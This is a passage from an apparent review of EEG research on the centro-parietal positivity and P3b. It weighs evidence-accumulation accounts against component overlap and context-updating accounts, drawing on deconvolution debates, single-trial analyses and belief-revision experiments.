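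This is strong evidence that a response-locked ramp can arise without accumulation. It does not show whether the ramps in earlier experiments, where people judged what they saw rather than what they wanted, arose that way. People in those experiments usually answered within about a second, so the brain responses to the stimulus and to the press overlapped on nearly every trial.

### Separating the two waveforms

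To test the earlier experiments, Frömer and colleagues used deconvolution, a kind of regression that estimates overlapping responses simultaneously. It assumes that the brain produces one waveform tied to the stimulus and another tied to the button press, and that the recorded voltage is the sum of the two plus noise.

On a trial with a reaction time of 600 milliseconds, the moment 400 milliseconds after the stimulus is also 200 milliseconds before the press, so the voltage at that moment should equal the stimulus waveform at 400 plus the response waveform at −200. On a trial with a reaction time of 700 milliseconds, the voltage at the same delay after the stimulus should equal the stimulus waveform at 400 plus the response waveform at −300. Every EEG sample gives one such equation, and a computer finds the two waveforms that minimize the total squared error. The method works only because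 reaction times vary. If the person always answered after exactly 600 milliseconds, 400 would always pair with −200, and no calculation could separate the two waveforms' contributions to the voltage.

Girard, Bishop and Hassall (2026), in *Song Familiarity Relies on Evidence Accumulation*, write the equations as EEG = Xβ + ε, where β is the unknown voltages that make up the waveforms, ε is the error, and X is a table of zeros and ones that shows which unknowns apply to each sample. They used 250 samples a second and a window from 1.5 seconds before each event to 1.5 seconds after it, so each kind of event added 750 unknowns. To avoid fitting noise, they penalised waveforms that changed abruptly from one sample to the next.

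Frömer and colleagues applied the method to four existing datasets. The first was the snack experiment by Pisauro et al., with 21 people. In the second, 40 people looked for the odd object in a circle of similar ones and said whether it was on the left or right. The objects were either intact or blurred. In the third, 17 people judged which of two overlaid striped patterns had the higher contrast. The patterns had faded in at equal contrast, and a tone marked when they began to differ. In the fourth, 17 people saw eight coloured circles for 160 milliseconds and judged whether they were redder or bluer on average.

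A standard analysis showed the usual CPP pattern in all four datasets. The voltage peaked at the press, rose more steeply on fast or intact trials, and was higher before the press on slow or blurred ones. When the researchers modelled the stimulus and the press together, this pattern was no longer significant in the response waveform of any dataset.

They also checked whether deconvolution would erase a genuine accumulator, using simulation code that Kelly and O'Connell had shared. The simulated decisions began after a variable delay for processing the stimulus and ended before a variable delay for the movement. The maximum delays were 0.2 seconds for both, or 0.2 for one and 0.1 for the other. In every version, signs of accumulation remained in the stimulus waveform, the response waveform or both. When the movement delay varied more, deconvolution assigned more of the accumulation signal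 to the stimulus waveform, where it appeared as a higher peak on fast trials. Of the four real datasets, only the search for the odd object clearly showed such a peak, and mechanisms other than accumulation could also explain it. The contrast dataset was ambiguous because its fast and slow trials already differed before the evidence appeared.

### Why a ramp is hard to divide

O'Connell, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing away common neural choice signals does not make them artifacts*, reply that deconvolution assumes each signal has a fixed shape relative to the stimulus or the response, which an accumulating signal does not. It begins soon after the stimulus and ends at about the time of the response, so it lasts longer on slow trials than on fast ones.

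Suppose the voltage climbs in a straight line from 0 at the stimulus to 10 microvolts at the press. If the press comes 500 milliseconds after the stimulus, the voltage 200 milliseconds before the press is 6 microvolts. If the press comes at 800 milliseconds, it is 7.5. This difference is real, and it is what researchers look for in a response-locked average. But the two voltages were also recorded at different times after the stimulus, 300 and 600 milliseconds. The regression can therefore reproduce both with a stimulus waveform that is 1.5 microvolts higher at 600 milliseconds than at 300, and a response waveform that is the same on both trials and so shows no sign of accumulation.

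No pair of fixed waveforms fits the ramp perfectly. The voltages at the same two delays after the stimulus differ by 1.1 microvolts when measured 100 milliseconds before the press, and by 1.7 when measured 400 milliseconds before it. But a stimulus waveform that rises by 1.5 between those delays is wrong by at most 0.4 microvolts, which is tiny compared with the noise in EEG. It is therefore hard to tell from the fit that the assumption of fixed waveforms is false.

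O'Connell and colleagues simulated both situations. When the simulated signal contained only a stimulus waveform and a press waveform, each of fixed shape, deconvolution recovered them perfectly and removed the false differences between fast and slow trials. When the signal contained only a ramp from stimulus to press, deconvolution assigned the early part of the ramp to the stimulus waveform and the end to the press waveform. Subtracting that stimulus waveform then removed most of the real difference between fast and slow trials.

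The ramp also reproduced two other results from the contrast dataset. One was the difference between fast and slow trials before the evidence began, which had left Frömer and colleagues with an ambiguous result. The other was that little activity remained after they subtracted both waveforms. They had taken this as a sign that deconvolution had not removed a real accumulation signal, but simulated ramps also left little activity, as did a noisier simulated diffusion process.

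These simulations show that the disappearance of the CPP pattern after deconvolution is weak evidence against accumulation. They do not show that the original recordings contained a ramp, since two overlapping fixed responses give the same results. O'Connell and colleagues also note that the size of the distortion depends on settings such as the length of the time window, and that the shared code used different settings for different datasets. With 17 people, an effect divided between two waveforms may also easily fail to reach statistical significance in either.

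The two groups largely agree about the choices between consumer goods. O'Connell and colleagues accept that the CPP in those data does not track the comparison of values that leads to the choice. They suggest that it reflects an earlier step, identifying the two items, which would explain why it peaks long before the button press. This also fits the moving peak, but they admit that nobody has shown that identifying the items involves accumulation. Until someone tests this, it is hard to distinguish their account from one in which the CPP is a fixed response to a relevant stimulus.

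Frömer and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the comment as of October 2026, but their original paper already contains part of one. They say that they have not ruled out an accumulation signal in the CPP. They single out the fading-ring experiment, in which the CPP paused when the fade did, as hard to explain by overlap, though they add that an account without accumulation might still explain it.

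Suppose that on each trial the voltage jumps at a random moment, and that jumps are more likely when the evidence is stronger. Fewer trials jump during the interruption, so the average flattens, then climbs again when the fade resumes. The interruption is therefore much stronger evidence against a fixed response to the stimulus than against jumps. However, this bend in the average was clearer on trials with similar reaction times. If each jump came just before the press, the jumps on those trials would have fallen at about the same moment, and the average would have shown a late rise instead of a bend. Jumps followed by a variable delay before the press could still produce the bend.

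### Evidence that does not depend on the slope before the press

O'Connell and colleagues list other findings that overlap would have to explain. Time pressure changes the CPP's height just before the press, even after controlling for reaction time, and the change matches the change in the bound that a model estimates from behaviour. When a cue misleads people about which answer is likely, the CPP is larger before a correct answer, although those answers are slower. In averages aligned to the stimulus, random fluctuations in the evidence also change the CPP's build-up in ways that predict what people do next.

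Many of these results come from O'Connell and Kelly's own laboratories, and the comment concedes that some other mechanism might explain any one of them. It argues that accumulation seems to be the only account that explains all of them together. This is a fair argument, but an account in which several signals contribute to the CPP has not had a comparable test.

Researchers have since separated the waveforms in other kinds of decision. *Neural decision dynamics underlying reinforcement learning and working memory*, from 2026, reports that the estimated drift rate still affected the CPP after deconvolution, but no longer between 400 and 200 milliseconds before the response. Frömer and colleagues could explain the lost effect as overlap, while O'Connell and colleagues could argue that the regression wrongly attributed the early part of a ramp to the stimulus. The effect that remained, closer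 to the response, is harder to explain by overlap alone.

*The late positive component in recognition memory*, also from 2026, used a different method, RIDE, to subtract activity tied to the stimulus, and found that a parietal signal in people recognising things they had seen before remained tied to the moment of their decision. The original analysis of the contrast dataset had also used RIDE and found the CPP intact. Frömer and colleagues object that RIDE removes only early brain responses whose timing hardly varies. A later brain response whose timing varies more stays in the data, and it can still produce a false ramp when researchers align the trials to the participant's response.

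Girard and colleagues avoided the problem of a single sudden stimulus by using melodies. Participants listened to piano tunes of 4 to 15 seconds and pressed the space bar as soon as a tune felt familiar, whether or not they could name it. Each note could add some evidence, so the researchers estimated separate waveforms for notes and presses from 26 people's data. A CPP appeared around the decision, and the response to individual notes also grew just before it. The result fits accumulation, but the note responses may have grown because listeners who start to recognise a tune pay more attention to the next notes.

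When evidence arrives in separate pieces, the centro-parietal signal does not always build up over the trial. *Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates* (2025) found mainly a brief positive response to each piece, with no consistent build-up.

### Looking at single trials

Weindel, Borst and van Maanen (2025), in *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram*, tried to find out what happens on each trial. Twenty-six people looked at two striped patches and chose the one with the higher contrast. The contrasts always differed by 5 percentage points, but their average varied from trial to trial. The same difference is easier to see between faint patches than between strong ones, so decisions were easier when the average was low. In some blocks people tried to be fast, and in others accurate.

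Their method treats each trial as a sequence of brief events. Each event has its own pattern across the scalp, which is the same on every trial, but its timing can vary. The researchers estimated the patterns and times together and found that five events best described the period between the stimulus and the press. They interpreted these events as two stages of visual processing, a shift of attention, the start of the movement, and a final positive event over the parietal electrodes, which they identified as the CPP. The time between the attention event and the CPP event grew with average contrast, as expected, since higher average contrast makes the comparison harder. A diffusion model fitted to those times also predicted how often people answered correctly, accounting for 83% of the variance in the accuracy blocks and 66% in the speed blocks.

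The researchers then aligned the trials to the estimated peak of the CPP instead of the press, which removes much of the smearing. The signal appeared to build gradually before the peak, whereas the movement event began abruptly. They also fitted a straight line to the last 250 milliseconds before the peak on each trial. On easier trials the lines rose more steeply and ended higher, and both slope and final height correlated with accuracy.

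A slope on a single trial does not prove the signal is a ramp. Suppose the voltage jumps from 0 to 10 microvolts halfway through the 250-millisecond window. The best-fitting straight line rises by 0.06 microvolts per millisecond, which is steeper than the 0.04 of a real ramp between the same two levels. If jumps are smaller on harder trials, the slopes will be shallower and the final heights lower, even without any accumulation. Weindel and colleagues acknowledge that their event-aligned averages fit both a ramp and a discrete event. They favour a ramp because easy and hard trials diverge well before the peak and simulated ramps produced similar results.

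Their method also assumes that all five events happen on every trial, one after another. It assigns a time to the CPP event even on trials where the event did not occur, so it cannot by itself show that every decision involves a CPP. It is better suited to timing the peak than to showing the shape of the rise before it.

### What would settle the matter

Liu, Yan and Hu plan to test how general the link between the CPP and accumulation is. They submitted the plan, *Is CPP an ERP marker of evidence accumulation in perceptual decision-making*, as a registered report, a format in which reviewers judge the plan before the researchers run the analysis. Chambers (2025), in *Evaluating the role of the centro-parietal positivity in perceptual decision-making*, accepted it on 12 May 2025 for Peer Community in Registered Reports, which organised the review. No results appear to have been published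 by October 2026.

According to Ching, one of the reviewers, Liu and colleagues proposed to analyse four existing EEG datasets, with tasks ranging from simple to complex judgements. They will fit a drift-diffusion model to behaviour and EEG together and test whether trials with a faster-rising CPP also have a higher drift rate. Since the answer may depend on how they measure the CPP, they will try three measures (build-up rate, amplitude and peak amplitude) and two ways of pooling trials. The six resulting analyses form a small "multiverse", a set of reasonable alternatives reported together. Another reviewer pointed out that these alternatives leave out earlier choices, such as how to clean the EEG.

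Failing to find a link between the drift rate and the slope of the CPP would count against the CPP as a general marker of accumulation. Finding one would do less to settle whether the build-up is real, because the link could arise without any accumulation in the signal. Estimates of the drift rate depend largely on reaction times, and component overlap makes the apparent slope of the CPP depend on them too.

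A more decisive experiment would need evidence that grows gradually, as in the fading-ring task, and decisions that take anywhere from half a second to several seconds. A response that always peaks 400 milliseconds after the evidence begins would peak 0.6 seconds before the press on a one-second trial and 2.6 seconds before it on a three-second trial. A steady climb to a fixed bound would peak at the press on both trials. Half a second before the press, it would be 50% of the way up on the one-second trial and 83% on the three-second trial.

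Experiments should also ask people to judge something other than whether a change has begun. In the fading-ring task, noticing the fade and deciding to press are almost the same event, so a bump triggered by noticing would also peak near the press. Noticing and deciding can happen at different times if people know when the evidence begins and must choose between two answers. The experimenters could interrupt the evidence at random moments and stretch the waveforms in their regression to match each trial's reaction time, as O'Connell and colleagues recommend. A stretched waveform fits the ramp from 0 to 10 microvolts exactly, because the ramp is always at 5 when half the reaction time has passed. Researchers could test whether stretched or fixed waveforms better predict trials left out of the fit.

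Jumps would still be possible with gradual evidence. Frömer and colleagues therefore call for direct tests against models in which evidence does not accumulate. In one such model, extrema detection, a person checks each momentary reading of the evidence and commits as soon as one is extreme enough, without keeping a running total. Stronger evidence makes extreme readings more common, so answers are faster and more accurate, as in accumulation models. In *Probing the role of sequential sampling and integration in decisions*, Hajimohammadi, Mohr and colleagues compare the two kinds of model by fitting them to choices and EEG signals together, in a task where people compare contrasts. Telling a jump from a ramp on individual trials would probably also require electrodes inside the skull, where the signal is much larger relative to the noise.

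## Context updating and the revision of beliefs

In accumulation accounts, the P3b is part of reaching a choice. For most of the component's history, however, the leading explanation was context updating, the idea that the P3b accompanies a revision of the brain's working model of its surroundings. Researchers built this hypothesis around the larger P3b that rare stimuli evoke, which accumulation explains less easily. Recent experiments that present evidence in separate pieces have also found that the CPP behaves in some ways like a signal of belief revision.

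### A working model of the surroundings

The psychologist Emanuel Donchin proposed in 1981 that each component of the ERP reflects a "subroutine", a processing step that the brain can use in many tasks. He suggested that the subroutine behind the P300 revises schemas, which are stored models of a situation. Donchin and Michael Coles developed the idea in 1988. In their view the voltage is a by-product of some process, like the noise of a working machine, and has no function of its own, so researchers have to find out what the process does. They recommended forming a hypothesis from the conditions that make the component larger or later, and then testing what the hypothesis predicts about the person's later behaviour.

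Suppose someone listens to a series of low tones with an occasional high one, and counts the high ones. A high tone doesn't fit her current model, so she revises it, whereas a low tone requires no revision. According to Donchin and Coles, the size of the P300 depends on how improbable the event seems to the person, multiplied by how much it matters to the task. Because the two factors are multiplied, a rare event that is irrelevant to the task evokes hardly any P300.

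On their account, when the P300 arrives depends on how long the person takes to evaluate the stimulus. McCarthy and Donchin (1981) had people read the word LEFT or RIGHT and press a button. Hiding the word among other letters delayed both the press and the P300. Asking people to press with the hand opposite to the one the word named delayed the press but had little effect on the P300. This suggests that the P300 occurs once the person has identified the stimulus, whether or not they have chosen a response.

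Other findings suggested that the model changes from one event to the next. Squires, Donchin and colleagues (1976) found that a tone evoked a larger P300 when it followed a run of the other tone than when it repeated, even when the two tones were equally common overall. Donchin also predicted that events with a larger P300 would be easier to remember, because they had changed the stored model more. Karis, Fabiani and Donchin (1984) tested this with lists in which one word was an unusual size. Among people who memorised by repeating the words to themselves, the odd words they later recalled had evoked a larger P300 than the ones they forgot. People who used more elaborate strategies, such as making up stories, did not show this difference.

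On this hypothesis, the P300 contributes little to the response to the event that evoked it. It is useful later, when the revised model affects how the person remembers the event and what she expects next. Two proponents of the hypothesis, Donchin and Coles, agreed with other researchers in *Context updating and the P300* (1998) that the processing behind the component is "not necessarily conscious".

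### What the brain would be updating

Verleger (1988), in *Event-related potentials and cognition*, argued that the context-updating hypothesis contradicted itself and could not account for important parts of the evidence. If the P3 reflects the updating of expectancies, the stimuli that evoke it should be unexpected at first and expected later. But in an oddball sequence the rare tone stays rare, so hearing one gives a person no reason to think another is likely.

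He proposed a different hypothesis, context closure, in which people doing a repetitive and highly structured task combine successive stimuli into larger units and wait for the event that completes each unit. *P300 Development across the Lifespan* explains that, on this view, a target that follows a series of background stimuli closes the series, and the P300 reflects this closure. The target therefore evokes a P300 because the person was waiting for it, and not because it departs from what she expected, as context updating holds.

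Donchin and Coles replied in the same journal that Verleger had misunderstood the model and read the literature selectively. Part of the difficulty was that the hypothesis didn't define "context" precisely enough for a single experiment to refute it. *Decoding P300 as a shared neural mechanism for oddball target detection* points out that Donchin never explicitly used the term "working memory". But many later researchers took the P300 to reflect the updating of working memory, a version of the hypothesis that is easier to test.

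Carrasco, Simmons, Kiat and Luck tested it directly, in an experiment described in ERP Info's *New Paper*, an account from Luck's laboratory. A dot appeared at one of many positions around a circle. People pressed one button if it was close to the top, bottom, left or right, and another if it was close to a diagonal. One of these categories was much rarer than the other. On a random 12.5% of trials, people then had to click on the dot's exact position from memory.

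Rare dots evoked a much larger P3b, and people remembered their positions slightly better. People with a larger P3b to the rare dots made smaller errors on them, but on single trials a larger P3b was not associated with a more accurate memory. Decoding the dot's position from the EEG after the P3b was slightly more accurate on rare trials, but the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.048).

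The best reason to doubt the memory version is that the difference in the P3b was enormous while the difference in memory was small. If the process behind the P3b were mainly responsible for storing the dot, the difference in memory should have been large too. Attention could explain the small difference in memory, since rare events attract more of it, and more attention could increase the P3b and improve memory separately. Luck had hoped to find support for the memory version but concluded that the P3b probably isn't related to storing things in working memory.

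The timing of updating is also a problem. Lenartowicz, Escobedo-Quiroz and Cohen compared cues that carried information needed for the task with cues that did not. EEG responses to the two kinds of cue first differed after 200 milliseconds, in a pattern consistent with a source in the prefrontal cortex. The P3b differed at 400 to 700 milliseconds. The brain had therefore begun to treat the informative cues differently well before the P3b, although the earlier signal might reflect the retrieval of the information and the later one its storage.

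### The outcome of a decision

A 2005 proposal by Verleger, Jaśkowski and Wascher brought the P3b closer to the decision without treating it as an accumulator. They compared the P3b in averages aligned to the stimulus and to the response, and found that it was not tied to either one alone. They proposed that it links perception to reaction, perhaps by monitoring whether the person's classification of the stimulus turns into the right action. Unlike context closure, this proposal gave the P3b a role in the current response.

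Nieuwenhuis, Aston-Jones and Cohen proposed that the P3 reflects the effect of noradrenaline on the cortex. Most of the brain's noradrenaline comes from the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem. In monkeys, its neurons fire in a short burst when the animal detects a target. The noradrenaline makes cortical neurons respond more strongly to their input. On this account, the burst follows the outcome of an internal decision, and the P3 is the resulting change in the cortex. Rare and important events produce a larger burst, and so a larger P3.

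Single-trial data give some support to placing the P3b near the decision. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* notes that one of the original arguments for context updating was that the P300 had no clear relation to reaction time. Later work, however, found that its timing follows reaction time closely from trial to trial. The paper takes this as a sign that the P300 is linked more to the behavioural consequences of revising a model than to the revision itself, and finds that the noradrenaline account fits better.

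In the context-updating account, the process behind the P3b happens after a person classifies the stimulus, whereas in the accumulation account it happens during classification. Updating has to come later because she can't know that an event departs from her model until she knows what the event is. Suppose she needs 400 milliseconds to decide that a letter is the target and another 100 to press the button. If the P3b reflects accumulation, the voltage starts to climb after perhaps 200 milliseconds, once the visual system has encoded the letter, and peaks at 400. If it reflects a revision of her model, the voltage starts to rise only at about 400 milliseconds and can still be growing when she presses the button.

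If the letter is harder to read and she needs 600 milliseconds to identify it, accumulation predicts a wave that starts at about the same time as before but climbs half as steeply. Context updating predicts the same wave as before, 200 milliseconds later. The noradrenaline account also predicts a delayed wave, since the burst follows the decision. Averaging across trials can make delayed waves look like a shallower slope, so researchers have to separate the two predictions on single trials or with evidence that changes partway through, as in the interrupted fades. There the CPP changed course during the decision, before a process that follows the decision would have begun.

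### Why rare targets evoke more

Both accounts can explain the effect of rarity. For context updating, a natural measure is the surprise of an event, defined as −ln p, where p is the probability that the person gave to the event beforehand. An event that she was certain of has a surprise of zero, and the surprise grows as the event becomes less likely. For accumulation, the decision variable starts from lower log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), when targets are rarer, and so has a longer climb to the bound. With the bound at 2.94, as before, the two quantities compare as follows:

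| Share of targets | Surprise of a target | Distance to the answer "target" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 2.94 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 4.33 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 5.14 |

The distance equals the surprise plus 2.94 plus ln(1 − p). When targets are rare, the last term is close to zero, so the two quantities differ by a nearly constant amount. Halving the share of targets from 20% to 10% adds 0.69 to the surprise and 0.81 to the distance. Nobody knows how many microvolts correspond to one unit of either, so we cannot tell the two accounts apart from a graph of P3b amplitude against rarity.

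In both cases, the probability that matters is that of the category. In the task that Kappenman and colleagues built, the five letters are equally common and so equally surprising, but the target still evokes a larger P3b because the answer "target" is rare. ERP Info gives this dependence on task-defined categories as a reason to link the P3b to decisions about actions, including mental actions such as counting. It also warns that existing hypotheses have difficulty explaining why the P3b to rare targets is so enormous.

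The accounts differ about when the effect of rarity should appear. *Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates* describes earlier findings that when people know one answer is more likely, their motor preparation starts from a different level, while the CPP starts from the same level but reaches a different height at the response. This would be expected if the CPP measures the distance covered. The difference in height is already present at the response, which is early for a process that begins after the decision.

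The rarity effect disappears when targets are far apart in time. This favours context updating, because an accumulation account with a fixed starting point cannot explain it. If the working model of recent events fades within seconds, the brain would have to rebuild it after every widely spaced event, rare or not, so all these events would evoke a similar response. An accumulation account could explain the result in the same way if its starting point depended on the same fading memory, but it would then rely on the mechanism from the context-updating account.

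### The size of a revision

Surprise measures how unlikely an event was, not how much it changed what the person believes. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and Dolan (2016), in *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs*, separated the two, since an observation can be very unexpected without changing those beliefs. Bayesian surprise is a common measure of the change in belief. For each hypothesis, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, multiplies this by the new probability, and adds up the results.

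Suppose a person starts a block of trials not knowing whether targets make up 20% or 50% of the letters, and thinks both rates equally likely. She expects a target with a probability of (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35. If the first letter is a target, its surprise is −ln 0.35 = 1.05. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the 50% rate rises from 0.5 to 0.25/0.35 = 0.714, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.714 ln(0.714/0.5) + 0.286 ln(0.286/0.5) = 0.095. If the first letter is not a target, the surprise is 0.43 and the Bayesian surprise is 0.027. By this measure, her belief changes about three and a half times as much after a target, the less likely letter, as after a non-target.

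Now suppose she knows the share of targets is 20%. A target still has a surprise of 1.61, but it doesn't change her belief about that share, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. Oddball experiments usually last for hundreds of trials, and the P3b to targets persists after people have had time to learn how common targets are. So if the working model consists of long-run probabilities, the P3b can't measure its revision. The hypothesis could still hold if people treat the probabilities as always liable to change and so never stop revising their beliefs. The effects of the preceding sequence give some support to this.

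Mars and colleagues (2008) had people respond to visual stimuli whose probabilities changed between blocks, and used a model to estimate the probabilities from the stimuli seen so far. The surprise of each stimulus under the model best explained the trial-by-trial variation in the P300. Kolossa, Kopp and Fingscheidt (2015) compared surprise and belief revision more directly, in a task where people had to infer which urn coloured balls were being drawn from. The P3b followed the surprise of each ball. Revision of the belief about the urn fit the P3a better, which is an earlier wave further forward on the head. In *Single-Trial Event-Related Potential Correlates of Belief Updating*, Bennett, Murawski and Bode (2015) had people learn which contrast of a changing pattern earned the most money. The P3 at a fronto-central electrode, again further forward than the P3b, grew with the size of the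 belief update.

*Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* tested whether a larger P300 always means more learning. People predicted where the next event would occur, and occasionally an event landed far from the prediction. In one context, this usually meant the source of the events had moved, so people should change their prediction a lot. In the other, the event was an outlier that they should ignore. Surprising events evoked a larger P300 in both contexts, but a larger P300 went with more learning when the source could move and with less learning when surprising events were outliers.

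This counts against the usual reading of context updating, under which a larger P300 should always mean more learning. The paper points out that the hypothesis survives if "context" means the hidden state behind the observation, such as "this one is an outlier", since both kinds of surprise require the person to revise her idea of what kind of event just happened. But that revision classifies the present event, so it is closer to a decision than to rewriting a stored model. The measured signal also began over the front of the head and ended over the back, so it probably mixed the P3a with the P3b.

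### Evidence in separate pieces

In most experiments on the CPP, the evidence arrives as one continuous stream and the person starts with no bias toward any answer. The running total of the evidence and the change in belief are then equal, since a belief that starts at 0 and ends at 3 has changed by 3. To tell them apart, an experiment must present several pieces of evidence with pauses between them.

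Parés-Pujolràs, Kelly and Murphy did this in *Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates*. Twenty people saw up to ten small checkerboards per trial, one every 0.4 seconds, each somewhere on a semicircle below the centre of the screen. The positions came from one of two overlapping sources, centred 26 degrees to the left or right of the vertical midline, with a standard deviation of 29 degrees. The source had a 10% chance of switching after each checkerboard. At the end of the trial, people said which source was active. Each person did 1,440 trials over two sessions.

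The evidence in one checkerboard is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two sources. At x degrees to the right of the midline, this comes to 2 × 26x/29², or 0.062x, so a checkerboard at 50 degrees counts for 3.09 in favour of the right-hand source. If the source never switched, the best strategy would be to add these numbers up. Because it can switch, the ideal observer adds the new evidence to her log odds and then moves them back towards zero:

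Ψ = L + ln(9 + e^(−L)) − ln(9 + e^L)

L is the log odds in favour of the right-hand source just after the new checkerboard, Ψ is the log odds carried forward to the next one, and 9 is the chance that the source stays the same (0.9) divided by the chance that it switches (0.1). The formula means that if a source has probability p now, its probability at the next checkerboard is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). Ψ can therefore never go beyond ln 9 = 2.20 in either direction.

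Suppose a person gives the right-hand source a probability of 80% (log odds of 1.39), and a checkerboard appears at 50 degrees on the right. The probability rises to 98.9%, then drops to 89.1% (log odds of 2.10) after she allows for a switch, so her log odds have moved by 0.71. If the checkerboard appears at 50 degrees on the left instead, the probability falls to 15.4%, then rises to 22.3% (log odds of −1.25) after the same allowance. Her log odds have moved by 2.63, almost four times as far, although the evidence was equally strong. A signal that follows the strength of the evidence should be the same size in both cases, while one that follows the change in belief should be much larger in the second.

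People came close to this strategy, answering correctly on 83.8% of trials, compared with 87.5% for the ideal observer. Going by the last checkerboard alone would have given 79.7%, and simply adding up all the evidence would have given 75.5%.

The CPP rose briefly after each checkerboard, and the size of this response followed the size of the belief revision better than it followed the strength of the evidence (p = 0.016). Checkerboards near the ends of the semicircle all carried strong evidence, but the response was larger for those that changed the ideal observer's belief more. There was no sign that the CPP also carried the running belief, even in a search of all 128 electrodes. Some electrodes showed a slow positive drift over the trial, but its height was unrelated to what the person should have believed.

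By contrast, as people came to favour one source, the beta signal over the motor cortex shifted towards the hand they would use to report that source, and the signal kept its level between checkerboards. Each new checkerboard moved the signal by about as much as the ideal belief should move. The researchers conclude that the CPP carries each revision and that the motor system adds the revisions up.

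The failure to find a running total in the CPP comes from 20 people, and slow voltages are hard to measure because electrodes drift. Earlier studies of this kind could not have found a slow build-up, because their filters removed changes slower than about one cycle a second. Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues lowered the cutoff to a tenth of that, and the same recordings did show a running belief in the motor signal, so the task was suitable for finding one. They also report that surprise alone doesn't account for the CPP's relation to the revision. This conflicts with the urn result, where the P3b followed surprise and the P3a followed revision. In the checkerboard task, revision fitted the signal better than the strength of the evidence did only at the electrodes at the back. Further forward, the two fitted equally well.

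### Two glimpses of the same motion

*Perceptual glimpses are locally accumulated and globally maintained at distinct processing levels*, a preprint published with its reviews in eLife, reports two experiments in which a gap interrupted noisy evidence that takes time to add up. Twenty-two people in the first experiment and 21 in the second judged whether moving dots drifted left or right. The dots were yellow while they moved together for 0.2 seconds, then turned blue and moved at random. On six trials out of seven, a second yellow pulse followed, always in the same direction as the first. The gap between pulses lasted 0, 0.5 or 1 second in the first experiment, and 0, 0.12, 0.36 or 1.08 seconds in the second. People answered after the dots had disappeared.

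Participants used both pulses but relied more on the first, and they were less accurate than if they had added the two perfectly. The length of the gap had no overall effect on accuracy, so they did not seem to forget the first pulse. The motor beta signal shifted towards the correct hand after the first pulse and stayed there through the gap. The CPP rose after each pulse and fell in between, returning to baseline in the longest gaps. Its response to the second pulse was 52% as large as its response to the first in one experiment and 58% in the other.

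The second response was larger when the first pulse had been weak. The researchers explain this with a bound, a level of accumulated evidence at which the decision ends. If the bound is 10 units, the second pulse can add only 3 when a strong first pulse has brought the total to 7, but 6 when a weak one has brought it to 4. On some trials the first pulse alone brings the total to the bound, so the second adds nothing. A model with one bound and two drift rates, fitted only to people's accuracy, reproduced this pattern in the CPP.

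The researchers also simulated a CPP that holds the total through the gap. For the two experiments, it predicted second responses only 19% and 13% as large as the first. A CPP that drops to zero in the gap and starts again predicted 53% and 35%. The reset clearly describes the data better, though its prediction for the second experiment was still well below the observed 58%.

A reviewer objected that people might simply have paid less attention to the second pulse, so the researchers fitted further models. A model in which the second pulse always counted for less, however strong the first, matched people's accuracy but not the effect of the first pulse on the second CPP. A model in which the second pulse counted for less only after a strong first pulse produced the right pattern in the CPP but fitted accuracy worse. The researchers therefore prefer the bound, though they acknowledge that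 the alternative can account for much of the data. The EEG was also too noisy for them to check the bound's prediction that some trials have no second response.

The reviewer also objected that people behaved differently in earlier experiments with almost the same design. They gave more weight to the second pulse, which a bound can't explain. In one of these experiments, by Azizi and Ebrahimpour (2023), the CPP was also larger after the second pulse. So in both experiments the CPP was larger after the pulse that people gave more weight, even though this was the first pulse in one and the second in the other.

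The link between the CPP and the motor signal is less well established. In the preprint, trials with a larger CPP after the first pulse also showed a stronger motor shift towards the correct hand, but a reviewer noted that the researchers had not tested this difference statistically. Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues did test such a link, and found that when a checkerboard evoked a larger CPP than its revision predicted, the motor signal moved further than expected (p = 0.025) and the checkerboard had more influence on the final choice (p = 0.008). Both results fit the idea that the CPP feeds into the motor system, but a lapse of attention that weakened both signals would also produce them.

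### Decisions without separate trials

People outside the laboratory rarely know when a decision begins. *Quantifying decision-making in dynamic, continuously evolving environments* (2023) used an unbroken stream of moving dots whose direction and coherence kept jumping at random. Most of the time the motion averaged out to zero, but occasionally it shifted towards one side for a while, and people had to notice and respond. These periods were frequent in some blocks and rare in others, and could be long or short. Because the jumps were large, a run of them could look like a real shift, and people sometimes responded when there was none.

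The CPP responded to changes in the evidence rather than to its total, and a change of a given size evoked a larger response in blocks where real shifts were rare. The researchers suggest that this may reflect greater surprise. Rare targets have a similar effect in oddball tasks, but this task had no discrete targets. A separate signal over the back of the head followed the sum of recent evidence.

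A higher bound could also explain the result. When shifts were rare, people were slower and missed more of them, and the activity before their responses reached a higher level. A model in which older evidence gradually leaks away could explain their behaviour if they set a higher bound in these blocks. But a change in how strongly the brain responds to the evidence had similar effects in the model, and the eLife editors noted that questions remained about other models. The experiment also could not show whether the motor system held the running total, because there were too few responses for the researchers to detect the difference in beta between the two sides of the head.

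*Neural mechanisms of evidence accumulation in continuous and categorical perceptual decision making*, a 2026 conference poster, describes an experiment in which 48 people saw seven checkerboards around a circle and either clicked on their average position or chose between two targets. They gave extra weight to checkerboards far from the running average. In the clicking task, distance from the running average also affected the CPP. This fits the idea that the CPP depends on what the person already believes, although the poster's abstract doesn't report the size of the effect.

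### Revived hypothesis or refined accumulator

These results revive part of the context-updating theory. The CPP is larger when evidence contradicts what the person already believes, and it falls back once she has dealt with a piece of evidence, even if she has not yet reached a decision. The results also reconcile the two explanations of the rarity effect, a longer climb of the decision variable and a larger update. The distance of 4.33 that the decision variable covers before a person answers "target" is also the size of the revision in her log odds, so a signal that follows revisions should be larger for rare targets.

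The accounts still disagree about which belief the brain is revising. Donchin and Coles meant a model of the surroundings that would guide later behaviour. The revisions in the checkerboard and dot experiments concern the answer to the present question, and a larger CPP goes with more influence on the present choice. Researchers who have looked for a link between the P300 and what people carry forward have found either a weak one, as with memory for the dots, or one that reverses with the context. The new results are therefore better described as a refinement of the accumulator account than as a return to the old hypothesis.

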